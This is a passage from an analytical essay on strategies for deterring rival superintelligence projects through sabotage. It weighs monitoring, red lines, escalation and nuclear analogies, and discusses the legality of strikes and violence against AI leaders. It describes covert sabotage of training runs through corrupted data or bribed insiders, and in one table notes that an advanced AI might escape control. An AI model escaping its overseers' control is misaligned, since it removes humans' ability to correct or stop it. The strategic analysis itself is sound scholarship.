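The second condition, monitoring, already looks difficult even with inside access. METR had a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and much other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded that they had not. If a company and its invited reviewers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a line, a foreign intelligence service will often be unsure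 too, perhaps even when it plans to respond to a crossing with sabotage.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold set out four problems with monitoring a rival's progress. Spies and satellites can count computing power, chips and data centres, but these may be poor guides to how close a rival is to superintelligence, because new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold also expects progress to come in rapid spurts, so a laboratory might make a breakthrough and deploy it before its rivals clearly understood what had happened.

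His third problem is the number of places to watch. At least a dozen American laboratories develop leading models, several more work in allied countries, and many operate at several sites. China probably has the easier task, because security at Western laboratories is lax, whereas Chinese companies have close ties to a government that restricts its own spies much less at home. The fourth problem is that spying can itself provoke a rival. A spy who can judge a project's progress can often steal its secrets as well, and a government that fears sabotage has reason to spread false information about how far it has come. Arnold concludes that states could miss a real bid for dominance or mistake ordinary activity for one, and the second error could start an unnecessary attack.

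The events of 2026 partly bear Arnold out. The acceleration at Anthropic shows up only if one counts models the company has not released, according to Peter Wildeford, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A rival that studied only the public models would have missed it. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He defended the decision partly because the details might give others a roadmap for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is Arnold's fourth problem in a friendlier setting, since the information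 that would best show how close a project is to the line would also help a rival reach it.

But Arnold may be underrating how much leaks out. Anthropic calculated its 26% by having Claude read internal messages and documents, pick out some 15,000 research tasks and rate how much of each one AI had done. Much of the material came from Slack, a workplace messaging service, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state needs only one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on most AI companies. A foreign agency that knew of such a flaw could in principle run much the same analysis. It could also read the company's filings. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic disclosed that its internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, had been worth more than its monthly spending on staff since April 2026. In *Measuring AI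 R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose the balance between machines and people in research budgets as one measure for tracking automation.

A determined intelligence agency could probably learn that a rival's research was becoming heavily automated. It would have more trouble learning when that research no longer needed any humans. Much of what it could learn depends on companies writing everything down in insecure places and publishing accounts of their work, and a government serious about a secret bid for dominance would stop both practices.

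Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would be threatening to punish a breach that it could not see without those inspections. To avoid this, he thinks, the state would have to threaten things unconnected with dangerous AI until the rival allowed inspections, and governments have good reason to resist such blackmail.

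Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage, which does not require the rival's consent. A state with fairly good but imperfect intelligence about its rival can then make a threat credible enough to get the rival to negotiate, and the resulting inspections improve that intelligence. The state therefore does not need inspections before it can make a credible threat, provided that its spies can learn enough at the start and the rival does not respond by tightening its security.

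### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. The United States has never said how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. Laws similarly require people to behave "reasonably" without listing every unreasonable act. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line as empty as "no AGI" would be useless, but think states could start with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it in regular talks.

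Deterrence does not need precision. Vagueness can even help, because a rival that doesn't know where the line is may keep well away from it. Abecassis's third condition may therefore be too strict as worded.

However, the comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks. If an attack blacked out half of the United States, everyone would know it had happened, and only the response would be uncertain. With automated research, both sides may be unsure whether the prohibited act has taken place. A laboratory that hands a little more of its work to AI each month may sincerely believe it is far from the line when its rival believes it has crossed it. Staying well away from a vague line would also mean giving up a great deal of useful AI, and a government that wants the economic benefits will be inclined to interpret the line in its own favor.

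### Slowing a project or stopping it

Abecassis also doubts the fourth condition, that sabotage would work. Developers watch a model closely during training, so they may notice interference well before the end and can return to the last good copy. Malware that destroys equipment rarely reaches all of it. By his account, even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it might have reached. AI chips may be spread across many buildings, designs and companies, and an operator who sees them failing can switch off the power. He expects missiles to have similar trouble reaching enough of the hardware.

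Hendrycks and colleagues are more hopeful about subtle attacks. Training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, so sabotage could go unnoticed. Hackers or bribed insiders could corrupt the data or the software that handles faulty chips so that the finished model is disappointing. A developer unaware of the interference would have no reason to go back to an earlier copy. This seems plausible for one training run, but it is harder to believe that a rival could spoil run after run for years without anyone becoming suspicious.

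Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies and a moderator decides the results of their moves, provide a little evidence. Abecassis reports that in two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly, and the situation was stable. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits the sample is small. The results also depend on what the moderators believe about sabotage, so they show what informed people expect, which is weaker than evidence of what would happen.

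Attempts to slow a rival can also have large side effects. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game of *Intelligence Rising* in Paris in which the American team cut off all chip exports to China to hold back its AI. The moderator then announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

Whether delay is enough depends on what the saboteur fears. A state that fears domination may be satisfied with it, since a six-month setback cancels a six-month lead. A commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's post counted stealing model weights as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A state that fears losing control of AI gains much less. Delay helps if somebody uses the time to make AI safer, but theft would give a second country a copy of the dangerous system.

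Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that insisted on racing. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less dangerous methods if other states reserved their worst threats for a recursion. These advantages are real, but a state could gain them without deterring anyone from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja say they do not believe a state would race at all costs once it expected such a strong response.

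Abecassis's fifth condition, willingness, depends partly on the fourth. A government that thinks its cyberattack has a one-in-three chance of working has less reason to risk retaliation for it, and the rival can work this out. The escalation ladder may help, because a state can prove its resolve in small steps before anyone has to consider a missile strike. But each step that fails to stop the project also shows the rival that it can withstand steps of that size.

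### Whether the price is high enough

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr found a problem with the sixth condition. A country loses its project whether it obeys the threat and halts or defies the threat and is sabotaged. If losing the project is the only penalty, they see little reason to obey.

An illustration with invented values makes this easier to see. Let halting be worth 0 to a country and achieving dominance be worth 100, and ignore the money it spends on the way. Let $s$ be the chance that sabotage succeeds. If successful sabotage costs the country only its project, racing is worth

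$$100(1-s)$$

The expected payoff from racing is positive unless sabotage is certain to succeed, so even a country with a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting past the saboteurs should race.

Now suppose that a country whose project is sabotaged also suffers a punishment of 50, such as heavy sanctions or attacks on its industry. Racing is then worth

$$100(1-s) - 50s$$

which falls below 0 only if $s$ is more than two-thirds. Sabotage has to succeed more than two times in three. The punishment falls only on a racer that fails, because a country that had achieved dominance could probably prevent anyone from punishing it. This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to drift away from denial, which strategists often consider more stable, towards punishment and the dangers that come with it.

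A country may also fear its own project. If there is no sabotage but a 10% chance that the race ends in a catastrophe valued at minus 1,000, racing is worth $0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 1{,}000$, or minus 10. A country that believed this would stay out of the race without any threat. The next table combines the risks of sabotage and catastrophe.

| Chance that the race ends in catastrophe | Value of racing without sabotage | How often sabotage must succeed, with a punishment of 50 |
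|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | More than 67% |
| 5% | 45 | More than 47% |
| 9% | 1 | More than 2% |
| 10% | −10 | No sabotage needed |

A government might therefore deter a rival as well by persuading it that superintelligence is dangerous as by improving its own malware. The government can share evidence about loss of control openly, and the rival has reason to listen to it. Abecassis also suggests research into combining threats with inducements, such as a promise to share the benefits of AI. If a country that halted received a share worth 20, sabotage would have to succeed only about 53% of the time, instead of 67%.

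The illustration leaves out the other racer. Halting is worth 0 only if the country that halts is then safe. If it expects its rival to go on and dominate it, halting might be worth minus 100. Racing with a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is worth minus 10, would then be the better choice, and the country would accept a risk of up to about 18%. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this, and write that a leader who thought the alternative was defeat might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than three chances in a million that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

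MAIM is supposed to remove the fear of halting while a rival continues, since a country that halts can still sabotage one that does not. This works only if both countries believe sabotage can stop a project. If they believe it merely delays one, each will be tempted to keep going in case the other does.

Abecassis is undecided on the seventh condition. Leaders often avoid risk, and one who expected to lose an enormous investment or start a crisis might hold back even if the calculation favoured racing. Fear or ambition could instead push a leader to race, and nobody can estimate the quantities in the calculation with any confidence. Private companies also do most of the development, and a government may let them go ahead because it fears spoiling its chance of winning. Anthropic tells investors in its filing that each version of Claude helps to build the next and that it expects this to strengthen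 its lead, though it concedes that the practice could pose a considerable safety risk. A company whose shareholders reward it for speeding up may give little thought to a foreign government's red line until its own government makes it do so.

### Lines at chips and data centres

Abecassis would keep deterrence but set the red line much earlier. His examples of where to set it are the manufacture of advanced chips and the concentration of computing power in data centres, both of which developers need long before they can run a recursion. The aim would be to prevent advanced AI development altogether, whereas MAIM lets it continue almost to the end.

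An early line better meets the first three conditions. A country could hardly train a leading model without the chips, satellites can find a large data centre, and a limit on chips is easy to state. A rival would also have years to act, so it could try sanctions and negotiation first, and sabotage that delayed a project by six months would matter more if the project still had years to run. Arnold's first problem remains, which is why the draft treaty restricts some research as well as chips.

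The drawback, as Abecassis acknowledges, is that people would have to wait longer for some of the other benefits of advanced AI. Drawing the line at large data centres also gets harder with time. They already exist, so a state that drew its line there in 2026 would be demanding that its rival give up something it has. The strategist Thomas Schelling called this compellence, and it is usually harder than deterrence because the rival has to back down in public. The threat would also be harder to believe. Attacking a rival that is about to gain an overwhelming advantage is drastic but understandable, whereas attacking one for owning too many chips would risk a war over a danger that might be years away. Such an early threat is much easier to believe if the threatening state limits its own chips too, as the draft treaty would require both the United States and China to do.

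## Whether the threat would make war likelier

A state that enforces a red line must consider how its rival will respond. Critics of MAIM think the threat would make war between nuclear powers more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues think the danger comes from the race for superintelligence, and that declaring the threat openly would reduce that danger.

### From a false alarm to a war

Suppose China and the United States both announce that they will sabotage any project that begins an intelligence recursion. Chinese analysts learn that an American company has moved most of its chips from serving customers to a secret internal project. The company is preparing an ordinary product, but the analysts conclude that a recursion has begun. The observation problems that Arnold described in AI Frontiers make such a mistake easy to imagine. China tries malware, which works too slowly, and then fires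 missiles at the company's largest site. The American president, who knows there was no recursion, sees an unprovoked attack on American soil and strikes the bases that launched the missiles.

Both governments can also foresee this sequence. American officials who expect such an attack have a reason to disable Chinese missile units or hacking networks first, and Chinese officials who expect that have a reason to move sooner. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, says that a state protecting its AI projects might attack a rival's offensive capabilities before the rival can use them, or even before it has developed them. He warns that this could trigger a major war between the United States and China.

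Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had given the same warning in their 2025 commentary. In a passage Mazarr later quoted, they wrote that each side would watch the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They attributed the instability to the difficulty of knowing when a rival's project has become dangerous.

The table uses invented probabilities to help show where the risk lies. Each is the chance of a step in one month for one country, given that the previous step has happened.

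| Step | In a calm month | In a month of crisis |
|---|---|---|
| It wrongly concludes that its rival has crossed the line | 1% | 5% |
| It attacks because of the mistake | 10% | 50% |
| The victim retaliates violently | 30% | 60% |
| The exchange becomes a major war | 20% | 30% |

With two countries watching each other, the chance of a major war by this route is about 0.7% over five calm years and about 5% over a six-month crisis. "Hair-trigger" is a fair description of the crisis but exaggerates the risk in calm years. Delaney thinks that if AI took months to years to reach superintelligence, China would probably have time to notice and respond. That would help deterrence, but it could also make the crisis last for months or years.

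Mueller sounds calmer in his own chapter than in the joint commentary. He argues that AI can cause a war only if it gives a leader a motive to attack and the leader judges an attack wise, given the likely consequences. He thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Leaders tend to avoid large risks they recognise, and wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because everyone can see how much harm they would do.

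This is a good reason to lower the figures in the last two rows, because a president who has lost a data centre would still have to choose a wider war, and might not. It is a weaker reason to lower the figures in the first two, because a leader who acts on a false alarm is making a deliberate choice based on bad information. Mueller himself blames many major wars on clever leaders who had fairly good information and decided badly.

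Mueller also thinks the smaller attacks are the hardest to deter, since they look cheap, safe and easy to hide, and that they can grow into small wars. Hendrycks and colleagues put such attacks on the lower rungs of their ladder, as an alternative to a missile strike. Mueller urges governments not to attack a serious adversary in secret unless they are ready for exposure and escalation.

China might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the result and try to put it to better use. They would then prioritize espionage, and sabotage would only damage the research they hoped to copy.

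### What a first strike would gain

Whether two frightened governments race to attack each other depends on what each would lose by waiting. Let $q$ be the chance, as a government sees it, that its rival is about to attack. Let $d$ be its loss if the rival attacks first, and $c$ its loss if it attacks first and so prevents the rival's attack. Going first looks better if

$$q > \frac{c}{d}$$

If $c$ is 30 and $d$ is 100, the government attacks once it thinks the rival is more than 30% likely to attack. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear can increase the other's, and both may pass the threshold even though neither wanted a war.

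A secure second strike stops this spiral. If the victim's submarines will survive and destroy the attacker's cities, striking first does not protect the attacker, and $c$ is as large as $d$. Even a government almost certain that an attack is coming then gains little by striking first.

An exchange of sabotage has some of the same protection, because a data centre is a target but usually not a weapon. A country that loses its largest data centre still has its missiles and hackers, and can destroy the attacker's data centres in return. Two countries with equally valuable projects would therefore gain little from a surprise attack, so the phrase "hair trigger" seems to overstate the pressure to strike first.

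That protection weakens if the AI in the data centre can be used as a weapon. If a model finds flaws in enemy networks faster than people can, destroying the data centre removes part of the victim's ability to retaliate. A government that expects to lose such a model also has a reason to use it first.

It also weakens when one country is far ahead. Mueller compares this to chess, where a losing player may gladly trade a rook for a queen. Suppose the leader's project is worth 100 and the follower's is worth 20. If each destroys the other's, the follower loses 20 and the leader loses 100. Retaliation in kind won't deter the follower, so Mueller concludes that the leader would probably have to threaten greater harm than damage to the follower's AI industry. A dispute over data centres could then quickly spread to many other issues.

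A state that already has AGI might also be tempted to attack others to preserve its advantage. For this possibility, Mueller cites *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash.

The location of data centres raises a similar difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues want them far from cities. Mueller mentions placing likely targets near civilians as a way to make escalation look more likely if an enemy attacks. A remote data centre thus makes an attack less deadly but also more tempting. Remoteness still seems better, since it is fairly certain to save lives and the extra temptation is speculative.

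### The comparison with nuclear weapons

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* says its framework is designed to prevent escalation. It compares the present with the early nuclear age, when the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly gave way to the stability of MAD. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think make nuclear deterrence work, and judge that AI clearly lacks four and may lack the other three.

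| What makes MAD work | With nuclear weapons | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | Missing, because nobody knows which advance calls for a response |
| Visible attacks | A country sees the missiles in time to react | Missing, because a state can hide a project or disguise how dangerous it is |
| A known attacker | The victim knows whom to hit | Missing, because AI could imitate another country's methods |
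| The means to retaliate survive | Very likely | Uncertain, because nobody knows what an advanced AI attack could disable |
| Retaliation succeeds | The enemy cannot intercept it | Uncertain, because owners can rebuild a data centre or move the training |
| Weapons stay under control | Missiles do not launch themselves | Uncertain, because an advanced AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Each knows that an attack would be suicidal | Missing, because governments do not yet think in these terms |

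The comparison with nuclear deterrence is somewhat loose. Sabotage takes the place of nuclear retaliation, but the counterpart of a missile launch is sometimes a rival's progress in AI and sometimes an attack that AI carries out. This is partly because sabotage under MAIM is supposed both to stop a dangerous project and to deter a government from starting one.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they drew the parallel with MAD mainly to explain their idea, and that their argument rests on the features of AI. Since MAIM works by pre-emption, a state would not need forces that could survive a first strike. The victim would not have to know who was responsible either, since repeated training failures delay a company whoever causes them. They add that MAD has worked even though its assumptions, including that leaders are rational, have not held perfectly in practice.

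Taken as a defence of the claim that sabotage could stop a project, this reply answers the objections about a known attacker and surviving forces. The objections about red lines, visibility and success remain, because a saboteur has to know when to act and do enough damage.

The reply does much less to show that the standoff would be peaceful. Mazarr attributes the nuclear peace to secure retaliation. He grants that both superpowers explored first-strike weapons, but says their political leaders always saw that a large attack would be futile. MAIM, by contrast, depends on an early attack being effective, since otherwise the threat would not deter anyone.

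The difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is clearest when a warning is false. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Waiting was tolerable partly because the Soviet Union could still have retaliated after a real attack. A government that doubts a report of an intelligence recursion can wait less safely, because if the report is true, it may lose the power to respond. MAIM therefore encourages leaders to act on uncertain warnings, whereas secure retaliation gives them good reason to wait.

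A government that discovers someone has corrupted its training runs may punish the wrong country. Russia could sabotage an American project and let China take the blame, and according to Wildeford and Delaney, AI could help by imitating another state's coding style and communications. But a victim that cannot identify its attacker has a weaker case for retaliating against anyone. Covert sabotage may therefore cause fewer wars than missile strikes, although it is harder to deter.

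The history of the nuclear monopoly is also less comforting than the comparison implies. After the first Soviet test, and before anything like MAD existed, crises over Berlin and Cuba brought the superpowers close to war. Stability came because both sides acquired nuclear weapons in large numbers. MAIM is supposed to produce stability by preventing either side from obtaining superintelligence, and nuclear history has no example of stability achieved that way.

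### Deterring the saboteur

A state that threatens sabotage can itself be threatened with retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney illustrate this with the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a significant non-nuclear attack on American infrastructure. The review did not specify whether that included a company's data centre, so a Chinese leader planning a cyberattack on one would have to guess. A missile strike would be riskier still.

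Under MAIM, a threat of sabotage is safest when it is too weak to work. If American threats stop China from attacking, there is no war over the data centre, but nothing holds back the American project. If they fail, China will be attacking a nuclear power that has reserved the right to reply with nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American policy as evidence that a vague red line can deter. But the ambiguity that protects the American power grid from cyberattack would also protect an American superintelligence project, and they do not explain why it would deter an attack on the grid but not on the project.

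They could answer that China would accept far more risk to avoid subjugation than to turn off some lights. James Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues gives this answer some support. In his account, a serious conflict between nuclear powers resembles an auction more than a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so how much it cares matters at least as much as its conventional strength. North Korea is far weaker than the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous, and its ruler cares more about staying in power than Washington cares about removing him.

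A Chinese government that feared for its survival might therefore prevail by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war than an American government that was only protecting a lead. But it could not count on this, because the United States would no longer think it was only protecting a lead once missiles had hit American territory. The contest would be dangerous even for the winner, because each side would compete by raising the risk of nuclear war.

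Mueller is confident that a sufficiently subtle or limited attack would have little or no chance of provoking a nuclear response. He adds that nobody knows where that threshold lies, perhaps not even the government that would have to respond. He also thinks that crippling the American AI industry by physical force would take more than a few small attacks with low casualties. Mazarr goes further and says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

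Mazarr's figure probably overstates the task, because a state trying to stop one recursion would not need to destroy the whole industry. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that the most advanced projects depend on a few very large sites. Destroying three or four of those might delay the leading companies, but only until they moved the work elsewhere, and it would still be a missile attack on the American mainland.

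Advanced AI could also make saboteurs more cautious. Fearon expects it to help countries penetrate one another's military networks, so a commander whose system fails will not know whether the cause is a fault or an enemy. If both sides have this doubt, they will trust their own complicated operations less. He calls this a mild force for peace. The doubt would make a government hesitate before a large strike on a rival's data centres, but it would also add to the confusion if a crisis had begun.

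### Earlier attacks on dangerous projects

American officials debated a similar attack in the early 1960s, when China was close to building a nuclear weapon. The Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action and got no encouragement. Officials studied air strikes and covert sabotage, and a State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the following month. Stuxnet, the best-known case of sabotage that governments did carry out, damaged Iran's centrifuges without starting a war. The United States and Israel are presumed responsible, but neither has admitted it. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over cyberattacks on American banks, and many observers saw those attacks as part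 of Iran's response.

Hendrycks and Khoja use Iran as their analogy for MAIM, and attacks on its nuclear program continued after Stuxnet. When Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the United States joined in, the two sides exchanged missiles for twelve days and Iran fired on an American base in Qatar. Iran responded much more mildly to the covert Stuxnet attack, which supports the idea of a ladder. But Iran had no nuclear weapons in either case. A closer parallel is 1969, when the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites after border clashes between the two countries. China had only a small nuclear arsenal. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react, and Moscow never attacked.

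These cases suggest that covert sabotage of a weaker country is fairly safe, and that governments usually hold back when the danger is uncertain and the target is strong. That is mild evidence against both the warning about a hair trigger and the claim that rivals will surely sabotage a bid for superintelligence.

Governments may also attack AI facilities in wars that are about something else. Mueller gives the example of a war over Taiwan, in which China or the United States might strike the other's AI industry to weaken its army or economy, or to force it into concessions. A government that lost a data centre early in the war might not know whether the enemy was trying to disrupt its logistics or to stop a recursion. Its response would depend on which it believed, because a state that thinks its rival wants a monopoly on superintelligence has more reason to take desperate risks. A declared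 escalation ladder would help little, because the fighting would already have passed its lower rungs.

### Whether the race is to blame

The main defence of MAIM is that its critics blame it for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs could lead a state to attack too early. They think frightened states would do so whether or not anyone had announced a red line, and write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate. On this view, declaring the escalation ladder, holding regular talks and allowing inspections could only make the situation safer.

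Frelinger and Mueller also see the race itself as a danger. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory in *The Manhattan Trap* to argue that a race to superintelligence would threaten international stability even more than the nuclear race did. They also thought the race would make loss of control more likely and weaken liberal democracy.

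A formal model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* partly supports each side of the dispute. It begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage, which fits Hendrycks and Khoja's forecast. The paper then adds, in turn, "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition fiercer and less stable. The result for pre-emptive strikes supports the critics, because a policy of preparing to attack makes such strikes easier to carry out. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually makes cooperation easier in textbook versions of the game. These results depend on the model's assumptions about payoffs, and leaders may see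 the payoffs differently.

Fearon disputes the forecast itself. He argues that if AGI cannot remove a rival's ability to destroy cities, reaching it first gives no military advantage large enough to justify an attack. But he worries that countries will respond to AI by making their nuclear forces more dangerous. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. If an enemy had a near-perfect shield, states might hide warheads in space or smuggle them into its cities. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. An AI race could lead to such a crisis even if nobody had threatened a data centre.

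The defence therefore rebuts the claim that the danger would vanish if nobody declared a red line, but it is less convincing as a case that a declaration would reduce the danger. Mazarr reports that neither government seems to expect a sudden defeat. American officials assume that they are ahead and will stay there, and most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. A formal threat to attack could disturb this calm. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military benefits, and declaring a red line against recursion comes close to officially stating that recursion could bring total dominance.

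A declaration would be more useful if the calm had already ended. If a ladder halved the chance that a victim retaliates violently, because the victim understood what the attack was for, and also halved the chance that the exchange becomes a major war, the six-month risk in the crisis column of the earlier table would fall from about 5% to a little over 1%. But if publishing the line made a government feel bound to act, the chance that it attacks after a false alarm might rise from 50% to 80%. If the chance of violent retaliation then fell only slightly, to 50%, the risk would rise to about 7%.

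Governments do not always feel bound to carry out their threats, and Mueller points to many examples of American and Russian leaders failing to do so in the past decade. This makes the second calculation less worrying, but it also means a declared line would deter less than its proponents hope.

The ladder may cause misunderstandings. Hendrycks and colleagues order its rungs mainly by method, from spying to missiles. Mueller expects a victim's response to depend a good deal on how destructive and outrageous an attack is, and he includes killing researchers among the possible forms of preventive attack. Even a quiet, deniable poisoning could anger the public more than a missile that hit an empty building. For the ladder to prevent misreading, states will have to agree on which acts are worse, and that requires the kind of detailed talks that rivals tend to avoid.

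In the same volume, Miles Brundage makes a distinction that would improve the idea, between a pre-emptive strike, which he thinks becomes likely partly because there are no agreed standards, and a threat to punish a clear violation of existing standards. He also favours a range of responses, each with a specified trigger. This is close to a declared ladder, but it works best when both countries have accepted the standards and can check compliance, and neither condition is met when one government announces a red line alone.

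Hendrycks and Khoja make a strong case for MAIM over an opaque, heavily fortified race, but Mazarr's plan for mutual restraint is a stronger alternative than that race. Both plans include talks and openness, so the dispute is about whether the threat of sabotage helps or undermines them. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will not accept inspections without strong pressure. The Cold War lends this some support, since Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. But it also suggests that it may take a great deal of danger to produce that kind of agreement.

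## Law, self-defence and the charge of inciting violence

Strategists have mostly asked whether threatening a rival's data centres would work and be safe, but the first public argument over Yudkowsky's 2023 essay was about whether he had incited violence by writing it. His answer depends on a distinction between lawful and unlawful force, so it matters whether a strike on another country's AI project could be lawful.

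### The reaction in 2023

On 30 March 2023, the day after the essay appeared, a reporter raised it at the White House. According to the transcript in The American Presidency Project, he first asked about the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He then quoted an unnamed expert from MIRI as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery and said several times that the government had a comprehensive process under way.

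Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* named its own Peter Doocy as the reporter and Yudkowsky as the expert. It also quoted Yudkowsky more fully, as saying that extinction was the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions. Doocy had shortened this to a claim that everyone would die unless AI development paused.

Nobody at the briefing mentioned airstrikes or a treaty, so the government did not have to say what it thought of the proposal to use force. The Independent's report, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023), led with Jean-Pierre's laughter.

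Other outlets focused on the use of force. Futurism described the essay as a call to "militantly put an end" to AI. Vice told readers that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten nuclear strikes on countries that continued the research, but the passage it quoted contains no such threat. Vice had a stronger case when it argued that an American or Chinese airstrike on the other country's data centre would start a war.

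Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he meant a conventional strike and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he adds that TIME gave him one day to write the piece, and accuses some opponents of inventing quotations in which he calls for "nuking" or "bombing" data centres.

He is right about the nuclear claim. "Bombing" is a fair description of an airstrike, but it leaves out who would carry out the strike and why, so readers who see only that word could easily imagine a man with a truck bomb.

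### State force and individual violence

The charge became more serious in April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters the same morning. The authorities allege that he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document in which he wrote that he planned to kill Altman (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to court documents quoted by the Associated Press, he wrote of "our impending extinction" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026).

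Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blamed Yudkowsky and other prominent pessimists. She told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*) that when such people keep insisting extinction is near, anxious young followers may turn to extreme action even if nobody calls for it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against treating people who want regulation or a pause as if they were violent extremists. Pause AI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on Pause AI's public server, and had asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and was told it would.

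The court documents support Weiss-Blatt on one point, since the suspect apparently feared extinction. They do not show that the passage about airstrikes influenced him. Her argument would also apply to anyone who publicly warns of extinction, including some people who run AI companies.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which Yudkowsky wrote after the attack, gives two reasons why his proposal does not justify private violence. First, lawful force is predictable, unlike a self-appointed attacker. Second, private violence would not work, because a ban has to hold everywhere. If one executive or company dropped out, others would hire the researchers and buy the chips. He contrasts this with coal, where closing one power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, whereas closing 5% of AI research would only slightly postpone the same outcome.

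The second reason, that companies are replaceable, is the better answer to a would-be attacker because it holds even for someone who believes morality permits violence. It also follows from the proposal itself, since nobody would need a worldwide treaty if an attack on one company could stop AI. Yudkowsky adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often. Some commenters disputed this, and one suggested that victorious movements play down their own violence, but the argument about replaceable companies does not depend on Yudkowsky's claim.

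The first reason is easier to challenge. One commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always supply it. The commenter argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament was faithful to norms the king was violating, and that modern states also make exceptions to their own rules and use violence capriciously.

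Yudkowsky tries to make the airstrike predictable too. In his example, North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. The United States and China tell it to shut the site down or they will destroy it with conventional weapons, and if diplomacy fails, they attack. He wants the warning to be blunt because he thinks Hitler misread Britain's polite messages about Poland in 1939. But clear warnings do not make force lawful, since a gangster who collects protection money can also be predictable and easy to avoid. The main source of law on the use of force between states is the United Nations Charter.

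### Whether a bid for dominance is an act of war

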